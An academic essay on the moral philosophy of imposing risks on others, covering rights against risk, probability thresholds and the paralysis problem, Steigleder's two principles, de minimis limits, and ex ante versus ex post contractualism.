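People can plausibly lose options without noticing. Simons recalls John Locke's example of a man who stays in a room because he is enjoying the conversation, unaware that somebody has locked the door. He stays willingly, but he isn't free to leave. In Oberdiek's own example, a bullet passes just beside the head of someone who has no idea she is in danger, and one step to the left would have killed her.

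The sleeper, however, was not about to step anywhere. Bowen allows that the housemate may have spoiled the sleeper's choice to go to sleep, but denies that she spoiled any later choice. The housemate risked ending all of the sleeper's later choices, but the sleeper woke up and made them as usual. Babies and people in comas are harder still for Oberdiek to account for. Placani (2017), in *When the Risk of Harm Harms*, imagines someone firing at a coma patient. This is plainly wrong, even though the patient has no options to lose. Simons describes a surgeon who leaves a sponge inside a patient, where it could cause fatal bleeding at any time. The patient is in great danger, but no choice he makes will increase it.

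Simons also compares two threats to a man sitting in a chair. One is a gun that will kill him only if he stays still, and the other is a device that will kill him only if he moves. The device closes off nearly all his options and the gun only one. But if he plans to stay in the chair for a while, the gun is much worse.

Oberdiek's defenders could reply that death would end all the patient's options, so the sponge makes every one of them less secure. This reply gives the right result, but only by defining "autonomy" so broadly that a loss of it is hardly different from a risk of death. The lost options then no longer explain what is wrong with imposing the risk.

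Placani argues instead that someone who aims to harm another person treats that person as less than an equal and so damages their interest in dignity. This covers the coma patient, and it comes closer to what a victim would resent. But Rowe objects that the insult does not depend on objective risk, because Beth insults Adam just as gravely with a blank cartridge as with a bullet. Placani also limits her argument to intended harm. She allows that recklessness and negligence may offend against dignity too, but doesn't work out when, and most risks that people impose on one another are not intentional.

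### Fault without a victim

A sceptic can draw the simpler conclusion from these failures that the housemate behaved appallingly but did not wrong the sleeper. Stephen Perry, a philosopher of tort law, holds that a risk of harm cannot be a harm but might be a wrong. The legal philosopher Heidi Hurd argues that it cannot be a wrong either. To risk is to risk a wrong, so it would be circular to say that the wrong consists in risking. Hurd and Moore (2002), in *Negligence in the Air*, also reject the view, common among lawyers, that people are only ever negligent towards particular persons and in respect of particular harms. They hold that a person can be negligent without reference to any particular person or harm. A sceptic can combine these ideas and say that carelessness is a fault in the person who acts, and that it wrongs only the people it harms.

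The charge of circularity is the weakest part of this position. A duty not to expose people to a risk of death is not circular, because it refers to death, not to a breach of that duty. But the sceptic can explain most of the signs of a right that Smith lists. Bystanders may use force because, for all they know, the next chamber holds the bullet, and the state may punish the housemate for her fault.

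The sceptic has a harder time explaining to whom the housemate should apologise. If the housemate repented but confessed only to a priest, she would still owe the sleeper an apology, though she would not owe one to the family across the street.

Slavny (2025), in *Relational Fault and Unforeseeable Victims*, describes a case that creates a similar difficulty. Ali sets off an explosion in a quarry without fencing out hikers. Bea, a hiker, narrowly escapes. Cat, who is paragliding miles away, is blown into the quarry by an unforeseeable storm and injured. According to the sceptic, Ali wronged Cat but not Bea, even though the fence he should have built was for people like Bea. Slavny argues that Ali did wrong Cat, but he also believes that pure risk impositions can be wrongful, so he need not deny Bea's complaint.

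Sceptics can also point out that courts almost never award damages for a risk that came to nothing. Handfield and Pisciotta, in *Is the Risk–Liability Theory Compatible with Negligence Law?*, show that this practice is consistent with a right against risk. They defend David McCarthy's theory that everyone has a right that others not impose risks of harm on them, and that anyone who infringes this right normally owes compensation. Suppose somebody exposes me to a 0.1 probability of losing 100 dollars. He can pay me 10 dollars immediately or guarantee to pay me 100 if I suffer the loss. Either option restores my prospects. If the loss never happens, the guarantee has already compensated me, although I have received no money. Such a guarantee would be useless to the sleeper, because nobody can compensate her once she is dead. An immediate payment makes more sense for a lethal risk, and Handfield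 and Pisciotta suggest one for a hospital visitor whom careless scientists expose to a small chance of incurable cancer.

### What Hansson's right needs

Because Hansson's right belongs to the person exposed, he has to reject the sceptic's answer and hold that a risk can wrong someone without harming her. He does not need Finkelstein's claim that the risk is itself a harm, or Oberdiek's claim that it takes away options. He would be unwise to base the right on either claim, because he would then have trouble explaining why it protects coma patients, or people who want safety only as a means to staying alive. He also does not need a single true probability, since the residents can complain about the drunk driver even if nobody can say exactly how likely he was to kill them.

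He still has to explain where the right comes from. The description of Stockholm University's research project *Towards a Risk-sensitive Account of Moral Rights* contrasts theories like Finkelstein's and Oberdiek's, which base the right on some separate good, with theories like McCarthy's, which derive it from the right against the harm itself. The second kind suits Hansson better, because the sleeper's right not to be shot would protect her poorly if it left her housemate free to risk her life as long as she wasn't harmed.

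Bowen sketches one way to extend the right, suggesting that people have rights against both harm and being put in a position where they could easily have suffered it. To illustrate, Bowen borrows an image from the philosopher Timothy Williamson, in which one ball lies at the bottom of a hole and another is balanced on the tip of a cone. Neither falls, but the second could easily have fallen. On Bowen's view, we can say that the housemate infringed a right without appealing to a special kind of harm or to a probability. But the word "easily" raises a version of the reference class problem again. If we hold fixed where the cylinder stopped, the gun could not have fired, so Bowen must explain why we should imagine the cylinder stopping elsewhere and not, for example, a different number of bullets.

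McCarthy's version is more precise. He measures the strength of the right by how bad the harm would be, weighted by its probability. Hansson cannot accept this formula, because it makes the strength of the right an expectation value, and he denies that the values of outcomes and their probabilities are enough to judge a risky act. Hansson can agree with McCarthy about why the right exists, but he needs another way to decide when it can be overridden.

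## How small must a risk be before a right against it gives way?

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick asked how improbable a rights-violating harm must be before exposing someone to it no longer violates their rights. He raised the question while arguing that a minimal state is compatible with natural rights. Warren (2026), in *The Background, Failure, and Aftermath of Nozick's Attempt to Justify the State*, contends that this argument fails at every step, but anyone who believes in rights still faces the question about risk.

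A strict defender of rights would answer that a right holds against even the smallest risk. If the stranger has a right that the driver not kill her, she also has a right that the driver do nothing that might kill her. Hansson calls this way of extending rights "socially untenable". It would forbid driving through her town, however carefully, and almost everything else. Martin Smith points out that a man who makes toast has a probability on the order of one in billions of starting a fire that kills his neighbour. The neighbour surely has no right that he not make toast.

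A rule against every act that might violate a right would forbid everything, including doing nothing. Philosophers call this the paralysis problem. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, observes that whatever a person does, there is some probability that it breaks a promise she made and has forgotten. Even someone who stays in bed all day to be safe may have promised to be somewhere else.

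At the other extreme, a right could protect people only against acts certain to harm them. Huemer replies that almost nothing is certain, so such a right would almost never apply. It would not protect the sleeper from her housemate's revolver. A right worth having must cover some risks and not others, and a theory of rights should explain which.

### A limit on probability

The simplest repair is to pick a probability, such as 1 in 1,000, and hold that the right applies only above it. Nozick thought this would not work for natural rights, because that tradition holds that "stealing a penny or a pin or anything from someone violates his rights". The tradition sets no minimum size for a certain harm, so it has no obvious source for a minimum probability. Hansson thinks this comparison matters, even though he accepts that a small probability of a large harm differs from a small harm and that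 a theory may treat them differently. Rights theories are uncompromising about one person disadvantaging another, so they have no principled way to call either a harm or a probability negligible, and any limit would have to come from outside the theory.

Thomson also objected that a limit would be vague, according to a project description from Stockholm University. This objection is weaker, because the boundary between childhood and adulthood is vague too, and the law handles that by setting a specific age. A harder problem arises wherever we set the limit.

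Frank Jackson and Michael Smith (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, imagine two skiers on different paths down a mountain. Each is about to set off an avalanche that will kill a different group of ten people, and a marksman can save each group only by shooting the skier who threatens it. The marksman believes that he may kill people who knowingly threaten others, but must never kill someone who does so innocently. He cannot tell whether the skiers know what they are doing. Suppose that he may shoot as long as the probability of killing an innocent person is below 0.05, and that each skier independently has a 0.04 probability of being innocent. He may then shoot either of them. But the probability that at least one of them is innocent is

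1 − (1 − 0.04)² = 0.0784,

which is above the limit. He may shoot the one and he may shoot the other, but he may not shoot both. This is the agglomeration problem: acts that are permissible one at a time add up to something impermissible.

The marksman could insist on judging each shot separately. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy responds with a case in which he can kill both skiers with one bullet. That shot has a 0.0784 probability of killing someone innocent, so the rule forbids it, even though the rule would allow him to kill the same two people with two bullets.

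He could instead count his acts together, so that the first shot uses up most of what the limit allows. Huemer tests this idea on criminal courts, since many people think it is always wrong to punish someone known to be innocent. Suppose each convicted defendant had a 1 in 20,000 chance of being innocent, a thousandth of the 0.05 limit. A million convictions would still include about fifty innocent people, so the courts as a whole would far exceed the limit. Counting each juror's record separately leads to a different absurdity. A juror who had already helped convict someone with a 4 per cent chance of being innocent might need to be 99 per cent sure the next time, while a newcomer on the same jury could convict at 95 per cent.

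### One person at a time

Aboodi, Borer and Enoch (2008), in *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty*, defend the limit by arguing that each individual can object only to the risk that he himself is wronged. For each skier, that risk is 0.04, and his complaint is no stronger because someone else is also in danger. The marksman may therefore shoot both, whether with one bullet or two. The same reasoning permits criminal courts, since any particular innocent person has only a small probability of being wrongly convicted. It also fits the idea that rights belong to individuals rather than groups.

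Huemer has two answers. One is that the problem returns when two separate acts endanger the same person, each with a probability just below the limit. He allows that such cases are rarer, and his other answer does more damage. Joe, a soldier fighting a just war, can end it in three ways, each of which would save many times more lives than it cost:

- He can shoot the enemy leader's brother, who has a 10.1 per cent probability of being an innocent non-combatant.
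- He can bomb a building that contains 500 people. There is a 10 per cent probability that they are all innocent and a 90 per cent probability that they are all combatants.
- He can let a computer pick one of ten cities at random and destroy it with a nuclear missile, killing a million innocent people.

If the limit is 10 per cent for each person, Joe may not shoot the brother. But he may launch the missile, because nobody in the ten cities has more than a 10 per cent chance of dying.

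David McCarthy gives a less exotic case, in which a man wants to get rid of a toxic chemical. If he dumps it in the pond he shares with one neighbour, the neighbour has a 1 in 1,000 probability of being harmed. If he dumps it in the river, each of the million people downstream has a 1 in a million probability of being harmed. A limit between these figures favours the river, although the probability that somebody there is harmed is about 63 per cent. Dennis McKerlie concluded that rights theories would imply that danger should be spread thinly. They could avoid this by giving rights to groups, but that would abandon the individualism that distinguished them from other theories.

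Aboodi and his co-authors could reply that a million deaths are terrible even if no individual's risk exceeds the limit. That is plainly true, and a sensible theory would include it. But then something other than individual rights must forbid the missile and be strong enough to outweigh the brother's right.

### Compensation instead of prohibition

McCarthy himself gives up the limit and holds that imposing even the smallest risk infringes a right. He thinks strong enough reasons can override that right, as hunger might override the pie owner's. He can also explain why dumping the chemical in the river is worse than dumping it in the pond, since it infringes a million people's rights rather than one person's.

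If making toast infringes a neighbour's rights by exposing them to a small risk, but is still permissible, then wanting toast must be a strong enough reason to infringe those rights. Smith finds it jarring that rights could be outweighed so easily, and other writers call this the "cheapening of rights". A person can agree that a starving man may eat somebody else's pie and still deny that a small pleasure could ever justify infringing a right.

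One way to give such rights more weight is to require compensation. Nozick considered both banning risky acts and allowing them if people compensate those whose rights they end up violating, but neither entirely solves his problem. In *A Right against Risk-Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis*, Holm (2016) argues that the view that rights are not absolute, and that every infringement creates a duty to compensate, has significant practical problems of its own.

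If a life is valued at ten million dollars, a one-in-a-billion risk of death is worth one cent. A man whose breakfast exposes his neighbour to that risk would owe him a cent each time, and collecting it would cost more than that. If he has to pay only when harm occurs, the small debts disappear, but dead victims can't collect and others can't prove what made them ill. In Hansson's leukaemia example, a company causes five of fifteen cases, but nobody can tell which five. A court could give each patient a third of full compensation, but ten people would then be paid for an illness the company did not cause, and the other five would receive much too little.

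If the right requires only compensation, it also permits too much. A rich housemate could play Russian roulette on the sleeper every night and pay compensation each time. To rule this out, the theory must say which risks people may impose if they pay compensation and which they may not impose at all, which was the original question. Some infringements may not require compensation either. *Rights Infringement, Compensation, and Luck Egalitarianism* presents two arguments against the thesis that they all do, one of which starts from people who infringe someone's claim through no fault of their own. Holm concludes that the paralysis problem seems fatal to a right against risk unless someone can adequately explain the limit.

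### Infinite and bounded values

Defenders of absolute rights have also tried to represent them as utilities in decision theory. An absolute right against being killed seems to require that killing someone be infinitely bad, so that no number of cured headaches can outweigh it. *How to Model Lexical Priority* (Smith 2025) gives the example of a doctor who can choose among three medicines. Each cures a fatal disease, but their probabilities of causing a fatal reaction are 0.2, 0.01 and 0.00000001. Since infinity multiplied by any positive probability is still infinity, all three have an expected utility of minus infinity, which gives the doctor no reason to prefer the safest.

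A better method gives each outcome two numbers, one for violations of the right and another for everything else, and uses the second only to break ties in the first. The doctor then chooses the safest medicine. But the method also forbids driving to the pharmacy to get painkillers for a friend with a headache, because the drive slightly raises the probability of killing someone and no amount of relief can compensate for that. Lee-Stronach (2018) defends this kind of priority in *Moral priorities under risk* and combines it with a rule that lets people neglect very small probabilities. The rule makes the trip permissible, but it is another limit on probability, and we can divide almost any danger into parts small enough to neglect.

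Other writers use finite numbers. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, describes the difficulty they face: if some benefit outweighs a small probability of violating a duty, a larger benefit should apparently outweigh a larger probability. They can block this step by capping the value of benefits. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the utility of saving lives approaches 100 but never exceeds it, however many are saved, while killing an innocent person has a utility of −1,000. No number of lives saved can then justify a certain killing, but a large enough number can justify up to a 10 per cent chance of killing. Smaller benefits justify smaller probabilities, which improves on a fixed limit.

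The case of the two skiers is a problem for this view as well. Suppose that saving ten people has a utility of 60 and saving twenty has a utility of 80. Each shot has a 0.04 probability of killing an innocent person, which has a disutility of 1,000, so the expected disutility of each shot is 40. Shooting one skier then has an expected utility of 60 − 40 = 20, and shooting both has 80 − 80 = 0. The marksman should therefore shoot one skier and let the other kill ten people, although there is no difference between the skiers. The ceiling also makes him extremely cautious about large benefits. If saving a thousand people has a utility of 99, he must prefer saving them for certain to a 98 per cent chance of saving a million. Finally, the 10 per cent limit follows from the assumption that a killing is ten times as bad as the ceiling, and we cannot derive that ratio from the idea of a right.

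### Steigleder's two principles

The philosopher Klaus Steigleder thinks the paralysis problem arises from considering only the person in danger. Drivers have rights too, and a ban on every risk would infringe their freedom. *Risk and Rights* (Steigleder 2012) therefore proposes that everyone has two rights: a right that others not expose them to risks of relevant harm without sufficient reasons, and a right, within certain limits, to do things that impose risks on others. Steigleder gives priority to the first right, because the person who acts can decide whether to act, while the people exposed depend on that decision.

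He then divides risks into two classes. The first, which he calls F-risks (for "freedom"), are generally permissible because banning them would restrict people's freedom too much. Some are risks of modest or fully repairable harm. A woman may drink coffee over a borrowed book if she is careful and can afford to replace it, but not if the book is a first edition with a personal dedication. Someone with a heavy cold need not avoid all human contact, because isolation would be a heavy burden compared with the illness others might catch. Other F-risks, such as those of careful driving, involve death or serious injury to single persons, but the person who acts can control them. A parent rushing a badly injured child to hospital may break the speed limit, but only as far as he can keep the added danger under control.

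All other risks are W-risks (for "well-being"), which people may impose only for special reasons. Steigleder names three such reasons: the informed consent of the people exposed, a more important right that is at stake in an emergency, and what he calls normative inevitability. A risk is inevitable in this sense if it belongs to a social practice that protects everyone's rights better than the alternatives would. Criminal courts are such a practice, even though they sometimes convict innocent people. Society must also act as an insurer for those whom such a practice harms. This comes close to Hansson's solution.

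Steigleder's account explains more than a limit on probability can. It distinguishes the careful driver from the drunk driver without any calculation, because only the careful driver keeps the danger under control. But he permits a dangerous act only when the agent can be "sufficiently certain" that no harm will follow, which implicitly sets another limit. A tyre can burst or a driver can have a stroke, and over billions of journeys careful drivers do kill people, so he would have to explain how much certainty is enough.

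The same car also produces exhaust. One car's fumes don't noticeably affect anyone's health, but the fumes of many cars together do, and no single driver can control the total. Steigleder classes this as a W-risk and leaves it to governments, whose rules should protect those exposed without stifling everyone else. He does not expect ethics to supply precise criteria for every case. That is reasonable, but it gives a legislator little help in deciding how much exhaust to allow.

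### Harms that would need explaining

Smith doubts that the limit should be on probability. He imagines a man who plays Russian roulette on someone with a six-chamber revolver picked at random from 100,000, only one of which holds a bullet. His chance of killing the victim is 1 in 600,000, and with enough revolvers it would be lower than the chance that making toast kills a neighbour. Yet a bystander could still use force to stop him, and his enjoyment would not justify the game. With enough revolvers, a limit on probability treats both the game and making toast as harmless, while on McCarthy's view both infringe a right.

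Earlier writers explained the difference in other ways. Nozick suggested that roulette has no value to society and is not a normal part of life. Smith replies that making toast would be just as innocent if hardly anyone owned a toaster, and that roulette would be no better if it were a cherished village custom. McCarthy appealed to intention, since the roulette player means to endanger his victim. But suppose the man's toaster is broken, and he plays one round because someone has offered him a slice of toast to do it. He intends only to get the toast, but his act is hardly any better. And if a spiteful man switches on his toaster only to expose his neighbour to a tiny risk, the neighbour still may not break his fingers to stop him.

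Smith's own proposal is that we have a right against harms that would be a normal result of what someone does. A result is abnormal to the extent that it would need a special explanation beyond the act itself. The bullet has to be in some chamber, so the victim's death would need no special explanation, however many revolvers there were. But if a neighbour died because someone made toast, we would need to know what happened with the wiring and why nobody raised the alarm.

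To make this more exact, Smith ranks possible situations by how normal they are, with 0 for the most normal. The abnormality of a harm, given an act, is the gap in rank between the most normal situations in which the act causes the harm and the most normal ones in which someone performs the act. Death by roulette has an abnormality of 0, while death by toast has a high one. Other people infringe our right if, given their act, the abnormality of our being harmed is below some limit.

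This solves the problem of danger spread across many people. If it would be normal for someone in a group to come to harm, then it would be normal for some particular member to, so the danger does not disappear when we consider each person separately. In Huemer's example, it would be just as normal for the computer to pick any one of the ten cities as any other, so all ten million inhabitants have a complaint.

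But the proposal can also favour the river over the pond. Suppose a high fence and penalties for trespassing keep people away from the water. Harm to anyone downstream would then be abnormal, even if there are so many people that the probability of harm to at least one of them is still about 63 per cent. Smith accepts that dumping the chemical there might not infringe anyone's rights. He suggests that anyone who still thinks the river is always worse should look for the reason outside individual rights.

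*Uncertainty, Change, and Three Accounts of Risk* criticises the use of normalcy in decisions more generally. In a situation that is already abnormal, an abnormal event may need no special explanation, so it is unclear how to rank outcomes by normalcy. Ranking them also requires more knowledge than estimating their probability. The paper's most serious objection is that the worse of two equally probable outcomes can count as the smaller risk because it is less normal. New technologies such as electricity and the car have changed the world radically, and the strangeness of a change is a poor guide to its probability. A policy that relied on normalcy instead of probability would make the world worse over time. Smith can answer part of this, because he does not want to replace probability. He allows that people might have a right against highly probable harms as well as against normal ones.

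Pollution is harder for Smith to accommodate. He treats a chemical in an unfenced river as a kind of roulette, because no special explanation would be needed if some people who used the water received a harmful dose. Coal smoke seems to work the same way. If even a little of it can cause disease in susceptible people, their illness is a normal result, with an abnormality of 0. No choice of limit can then exempt the risk, so Smith's account may prohibit heating a kitchen with coal even though it permits using a toaster.

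### Risks that nobody can detect

Regulators often avoid these questions by treating very small risks as negligible, or "de minimis". Hansson reports that the cut-offs most often proposed for lethal risks are probabilities of 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million, and that proposals above 1 in 10,000 are hard to find. He presents these figures as levels that people accept, which does not show that risks at those levels are acceptable.

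Another idea, which Hansson calls untenable, is that we need not worry about effects nobody can detect. The Health Physics Society, an American organisation of radiation-safety specialists, took this position in 1996, when it advised against estimating risks below a certain dose of radiation and recommended emphasising that no increase in harm was detectable there. Hansson objects that an undetectable effect can be large. As a rough rule, studies of human populations can reliably detect an increase in a disease only if it is at least 10 per cent of the usual rate. For common lethal conditions such as coronary disease and lung cancer, the usual lifetime probability is around 10 per cent. Ten per cent of that is 1 per cent, so a substance could kill 1 in 100 of the people exposed to it without any study being able to show it.

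The smallest risk a study can detect, about 1 in 100, is 100 times the 1 in 10,000 that hardly any proposed cut-off exceeds, and 10,000 times the strictest common cut-off of 1 in a million. Hansson calls this difference of two to four orders of magnitude an "ethical gap", and he thinks surprisingly few risk assessors know about it. Regulators can try to bridge it with safety factors. If they accept a probability of 1 in 100,000, they need a factor of 1,000. When harm is proportional to dose, they can then permit at most a thousandth of the smallest dose whose effects a study could detect.

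Whether an effect is detectable also depends on facts that have no moral importance. In a companion to the leukaemia example, Hansson imagines a chemical that gives 0.5 per cent of the people exposed to it a liver cancer that almost nobody else gets, so doctors can identify every victim. People exposed to a chemical that adds the same number of cases to a common disease have no weaker a claim, even though the increase cannot be distinguished from random variation.

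A cut-off at a very low probability is easier to defend. Hansson agrees that a danger that kills one person in a billion should not have high priority. But people can still have a claim against a low-priority danger, and small dangers add up just as the marksman's shots do. If ten million people are each exposed to a 1 in 100,000 probability of death, about 100 of them will die. A person exposed to a thousand independent dangers of that size has about a 1 per cent probability of dying from one of them. A cut-off for each danger protects her only if somebody also limits the number of dangers, and we can't work out who should do that from her right against any one driver or factory.

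A rights theory can explain why the driver needs a justification for putting the stranger at risk, but not yet what justification would be good enough. A lower probability of harm strengthens the driver's case but is not enough, since Smith's roulette player could not justify himself by adding more revolvers to lower the risk. The stranger might also reasonably want to know whether anyone asked her about the traffic in her town and what she gets out of it.

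## Can consent or a social contract settle which risks may be imposed?

Nobody asked the stranger whether she accepted the risk from traffic in her town. If the driver had asked and she had agreed, she would have little to complain about, because people may accept risks that others may not force on them. Consent is an attractive answer to the exemption problem because it lets the person who holds the right not to be exposed to risk decide. Contract theories extend this idea from single agreements to the rules of a whole society, which they justify by what everyone accepts or would accept under suitable conditions.

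### What makes consent valid

A builder who agrees to work on a high scaffold accepts the risk of falling. Her agreement counts for little if the foreman threatened her or lied about the scaffold's condition. It also counts for less if her only alternative is to let her children go hungry, even if she knows the danger and nobody has threatened her. Valid consent therefore requires information, freedom from force and a real alternative.

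It is often hard to say whether someone has a real alternative to facing a risk. Under the legal doctrine of assumption of risk, someone who knows about a danger and goes ahead anyway tacitly consents to whatever follows. Fried (2015), in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?*, points out that people can avoid most risks, if only by giving up the activity that exposes them. The stranger could keep away from roads or move to an island without cars. Staying in town amounts to consent only if we could reasonably expect her to go to such lengths, which we cannot determine from her behaviour.

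The philosopher T. M. Scanlon puts less weight on whether people chose a danger than on how good a choice they had. In his view, people in a good enough position may have no complaint about what happens to them, even if they did not actively choose it. Officials can help put them in that position by warning them and taking reasonable precautions. This view is more plausible than assumption of risk, but it requires us to decide how much protection officials owe people before we can say how much their consent counts. In his 2013 book, Hansson warns against using consent as an excuse for exposing people to risk. A builder's signed contract shows that she took the job, but not that the scaffold was as safe as she could fairly demand.

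### A society of stalemates

Even if we knew what made consent valid, nobody could get it from everyone they put at risk. Hansson points out that a driver would need permission from everyone in the town, and a household that burns coal would need it from everyone who breathes the smoke. If the household can veto the driver's trip, the driver can veto the household's stove, producing what he calls a "society of stalemates". The two might trade permissions, but thousands of other people would have to join the trade, and any one of them could hold out for a better deal.

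This argument is strongest against small risks that many people impose on many others, and weaker when a single project endangers a single community. Fried imagines a toxic waste dump near a poor town she calls Poorville. That site may have the highest total net benefit, because a dump lowers land values less there than in a richer town. But the residents bear most of the danger and get at best an ordinary share of the benefits, and they might refuse any sum anyone is likely to offer.

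Fried is sympathetic to giving Poorville's residents a veto if the burden on society is manageable. She doubts that this could become a general rule, since many public works concentrate their burdens on one group, and a veto for every such group would soon bring back the stalemate. Extra votes would protect the residents less, because the majority could still outvote them. It is also unclear why each resident should get two votes rather than ten.

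### Agreement behind a veil

Since universal agreement cannot be reached, many contract theorists ask what people would agree to. The American philosopher John Rawls imagined self-interested parties choosing principles for their society from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing who they will be. Rawls thought that they would choose by maximin, while Harsanyi thought that they would maximise expected utility. Hansson concludes from the debate that we cannot assume that all the parties would follow the same rule for choosing under risk.

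Parties to a social contract may never agree about traffic if they use different rules for choosing under risk. Someone who looks only at the worst outcome will vote to ban cars if cars could kill her and a ban could not, while someone who maximises expected utility will accept a small chance of death for enough convenience. The parties would agree if a theorist stipulated that they all use the same rule, but Hansson replies that the rule for individual choice would then have solved the problem, with little help from the contract.

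This is a good objection to agreements behind a veil, but some contract theories do not use a veil. Scanlon set out the best known of these, usually called contractualism, in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). Hansson does not discuss it in his 2004 paper.

### What nobody could reasonably reject

Scanlon holds that an act is wrong if it would be forbidden by any set of principles that nobody could reasonably reject "as a basis for informed, unforced, general agreement". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism* explains that the people in this test know their own circumstances. They consider everyone's interests because they want to be able to justify themselves to others, not because they might turn out to be any one of those people.

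To test a principle, we compare the strongest objection any one person has to it with the strongest objection any one person has to each alternative. A person cannot reasonably reject a principle because it burdens them if every alternative would burden someone else more. We do not add different people's objections together. In Scanlon's example, Jones is suffering painful electric shocks in a television transmitter room, and his rescuers can free him only by interrupting the broadcast of a World Cup match. Millions of viewers would be annoyed, but none has an objection nearly as strong as his, so the rescuers must interrupt the broadcast.

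People can also object to how a principle burdens them. The encyclopedia's example is a principle that distributes burdens by race. A person can reject it even if a random distribution would have left her equally badly off. The residents of Poorville might have a similar objection if the company picked their town because poor people are easier to ignore. Contractualists can therefore consider more than outcomes and probabilities, as Hansson demands of a moral theory. But they still need to say how strong an objection to a risk is.

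### One chance in a million, a million times

Suppose a vaccine would spare each of a million people a week of flu but has an independent one-in-a-million chance of killing each of them. Contractualists disagree about whether anyone could reasonably reject a principle that permits its use.

Ex ante contractualists judge objections by people's prospects before the outcome is known. The vaccine gives each person a one-in-a-million chance of death, so each person's objection to it has a millionth of the strength of an objection to certain death. Most people would take that chance to avoid a week in bed, so everyone can accept the vaccine.

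Ex post contractualists judge objections by how people will actually fare. The probability that at least one person dies is

1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 0.63.

Anyone who dies from the vaccine will have a far stronger objection to the programme than the others would have had to a week of flu without it. On this view, giving the vaccine will probably wrong somebody, even though everyone would have been glad to take it.

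Ex post contractualists must still decide what to do about the 37 per cent chance that nobody dies. Some of them count a death in full only if they know that somebody will die. Steuwer (2021), in *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk*, argues that this gives too much weight to a small difference. If a coin toss will harm either A or B, somebody seems certain to be harmed, but the coin could land on its edge and harm nobody. That remote possibility should not change the verdict.

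Steuwer suggests that defenders of the ex post view should instead weight the objection of whoever turns out worst off by the probability that she is harmed. With the vaccine, the worst-off person then has about 63 per cent of a full objection to death, the second worst-off about 26 per cent and the third about 8 per cent. Even 63 per cent of an objection to death greatly outweighs an objection to flu, so the ex post view still forbids the vaccine.

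### Why neither view is comfortable

Almost any useful activity will kill somebody if enough people do it for long enough. Judging every activity ex post would therefore rule out driving, flying and putting up tall buildings, a result Fried calls "moral gridlock", using John Broome's term. This is the same stalemate Hansson describes, except that the vetoes come from imagined victims. Ashford (2003) argues in *The demandingness of Scanlon's contractualism* that contractualism would remain exceedingly demanding in any state of the world that people could realistically bring about.

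Scanlon originally took the ex post view, but he thought that banning every activity that might seriously injure someone would be "too confining", so he permitted such activities if people took reasonable precautions. He later changed his position, crediting an early version of a paper by the philosopher Johann Frick.

Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, sets out Frick's argument. A virus will kill a million children unless they are vaccinated. One vaccine is certain to save them all but will paralyse one leg in each child. Another gives each child an independent 99.9 per cent chance of a full recovery and a 0.1 per cent chance of death. Suppose full health is worth 10, life with a paralysed leg 8 and death 0. Anyone who cared only about one child, Ann, would choose the riskier vaccine, because its expected value for her is 9.99 rather than 8. The same is true of every other child,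 so officials who choose the riskier vaccine can tell each family that they did what was best for that child on the evidence they had. About 1,000 children will die, but an ex post contractualist would have to prevent those deaths by giving all million children the vaccine that paralyses a leg.

Frick would not permit a vaccine that was certain to fail 1,000 children whom officials could already name. Those children could reject it because it never offered them a good prospect. Rüger replies that Frick's ex ante view makes too much depend on knowing names. In Rüger's example, a villain has locked 26 hostages in opaque boxes, 25 made of heavy glass and one of ordinary glass. He offers to shoot either at the ordinary box, which will kill the person inside, or at the other 25, where flying glass will disfigure the hostages and reduce the value of their lives from 10 to 9.5. Nobody knows who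 is in which box. Each hostage's expected value is 25/26 × 10 ≈ 9.62 if the villain shoots at the ordinary box, and 1/26 × 10 + 25/26 × 9.5 ≈ 9.52 if he shoots at the others. The ex ante view therefore favours shooting at the ordinary box. If everyone could see that a hostage named Zeta was inside it, the view would favour saving her.

The number of hostages also affects the answer. With only 20 heavy boxes, the two options would be equally good for everyone, because 20 losses of 0.5 add up to one loss of 10. When everyone has the same prospects, comparing those prospects gives the same result as adding up losses across people, the method contractualists wanted to avoid.

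When the danger is unequal, the ex ante view can go wrong in the other direction. In another of Frick's cases, a trapped miner called Jones will die unless his employer pays for a costly rescue. The same money could reduce each of 100 other miners' risk of a fatal accident from 3 to 1 per cent, which would save two lives on average. None of the 100 has as strong an objection as Jones, so Frick would rescue him. With 1,000 other miners, rescuing Jones would lead to twenty more deaths among them on average. Frick concedes that at some such point his view goes too far and other moral principles must correct it. John (2014), in *Risk, Contractualism, and Rose's "Prevention Paradox"*, similarly concludes that ex ante contractualism identifies considerations that any ethics of risk needs, even if it cannot provide a complete one.

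Steuwer proposes a compromise in which the strength of an objection depends on whether the victim's fate is already fixed. If the flu vaccine kills anyone who has a certain gene, a person with that gene is certain to die if vaccinated, so her objection counts in full even though nobody can name her. If the deaths are truly random, each person's objection is only a millionth as strong. This would protect the hostage in the ordinary box. But whether the vaccine is permissible would then depend on a biological detail that the officials may be unable to discover, and that doesn't affect what any of the million people can know when they decide.

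Others have tried to combine the two points of view. Suppose a town lets its ambulances speed because this saves five patients for every pedestrian it kills. One day an ambulance is about to hit a pedestrian, and braking would save him but kill five patients. The philosopher Frances Kamm holds that the driver must brake, even if the pedestrian once agreed to the policy. In *Contractualism and risk imposition* (2008), James Lenman defends a similar view, arguing that if a policy is unacceptable at some point, it is plausibly unacceptable throughout. He would also ask the parents of a child killed by a careful lorry driver to make allowance for what the driver could have known.

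Fried objects that the parents' point of view makes no difference if they must judge the driver only by what he could have known. If they may also judge him by what he could not have known, she argues, a careful driver can turn out to have acted wrongly through bad luck. She also sees no reason to seek agreement just before the collision rather than when the town adopted the policy. The pedestrian was the same person at both times, and he knew less about his fate when he agreed to the policy.

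### Some fly and others live below

The flu vaccine gives everyone the same prospect of benefit and harm, but many common activities do not. In *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, Endörfer (2025) considers Jeb, an Amish farmer who gains nothing from air travel but lives under a flight path, where falling debris could injure him. On the ex ante view, Jeb's objection to a tiny chance of injury is weaker than a passenger's objection to never flying, so the flights may continue. Rahul Kumar, who defends this view, adds that airlines must take due care and that anyone injured by debris must have a claim to compensation.

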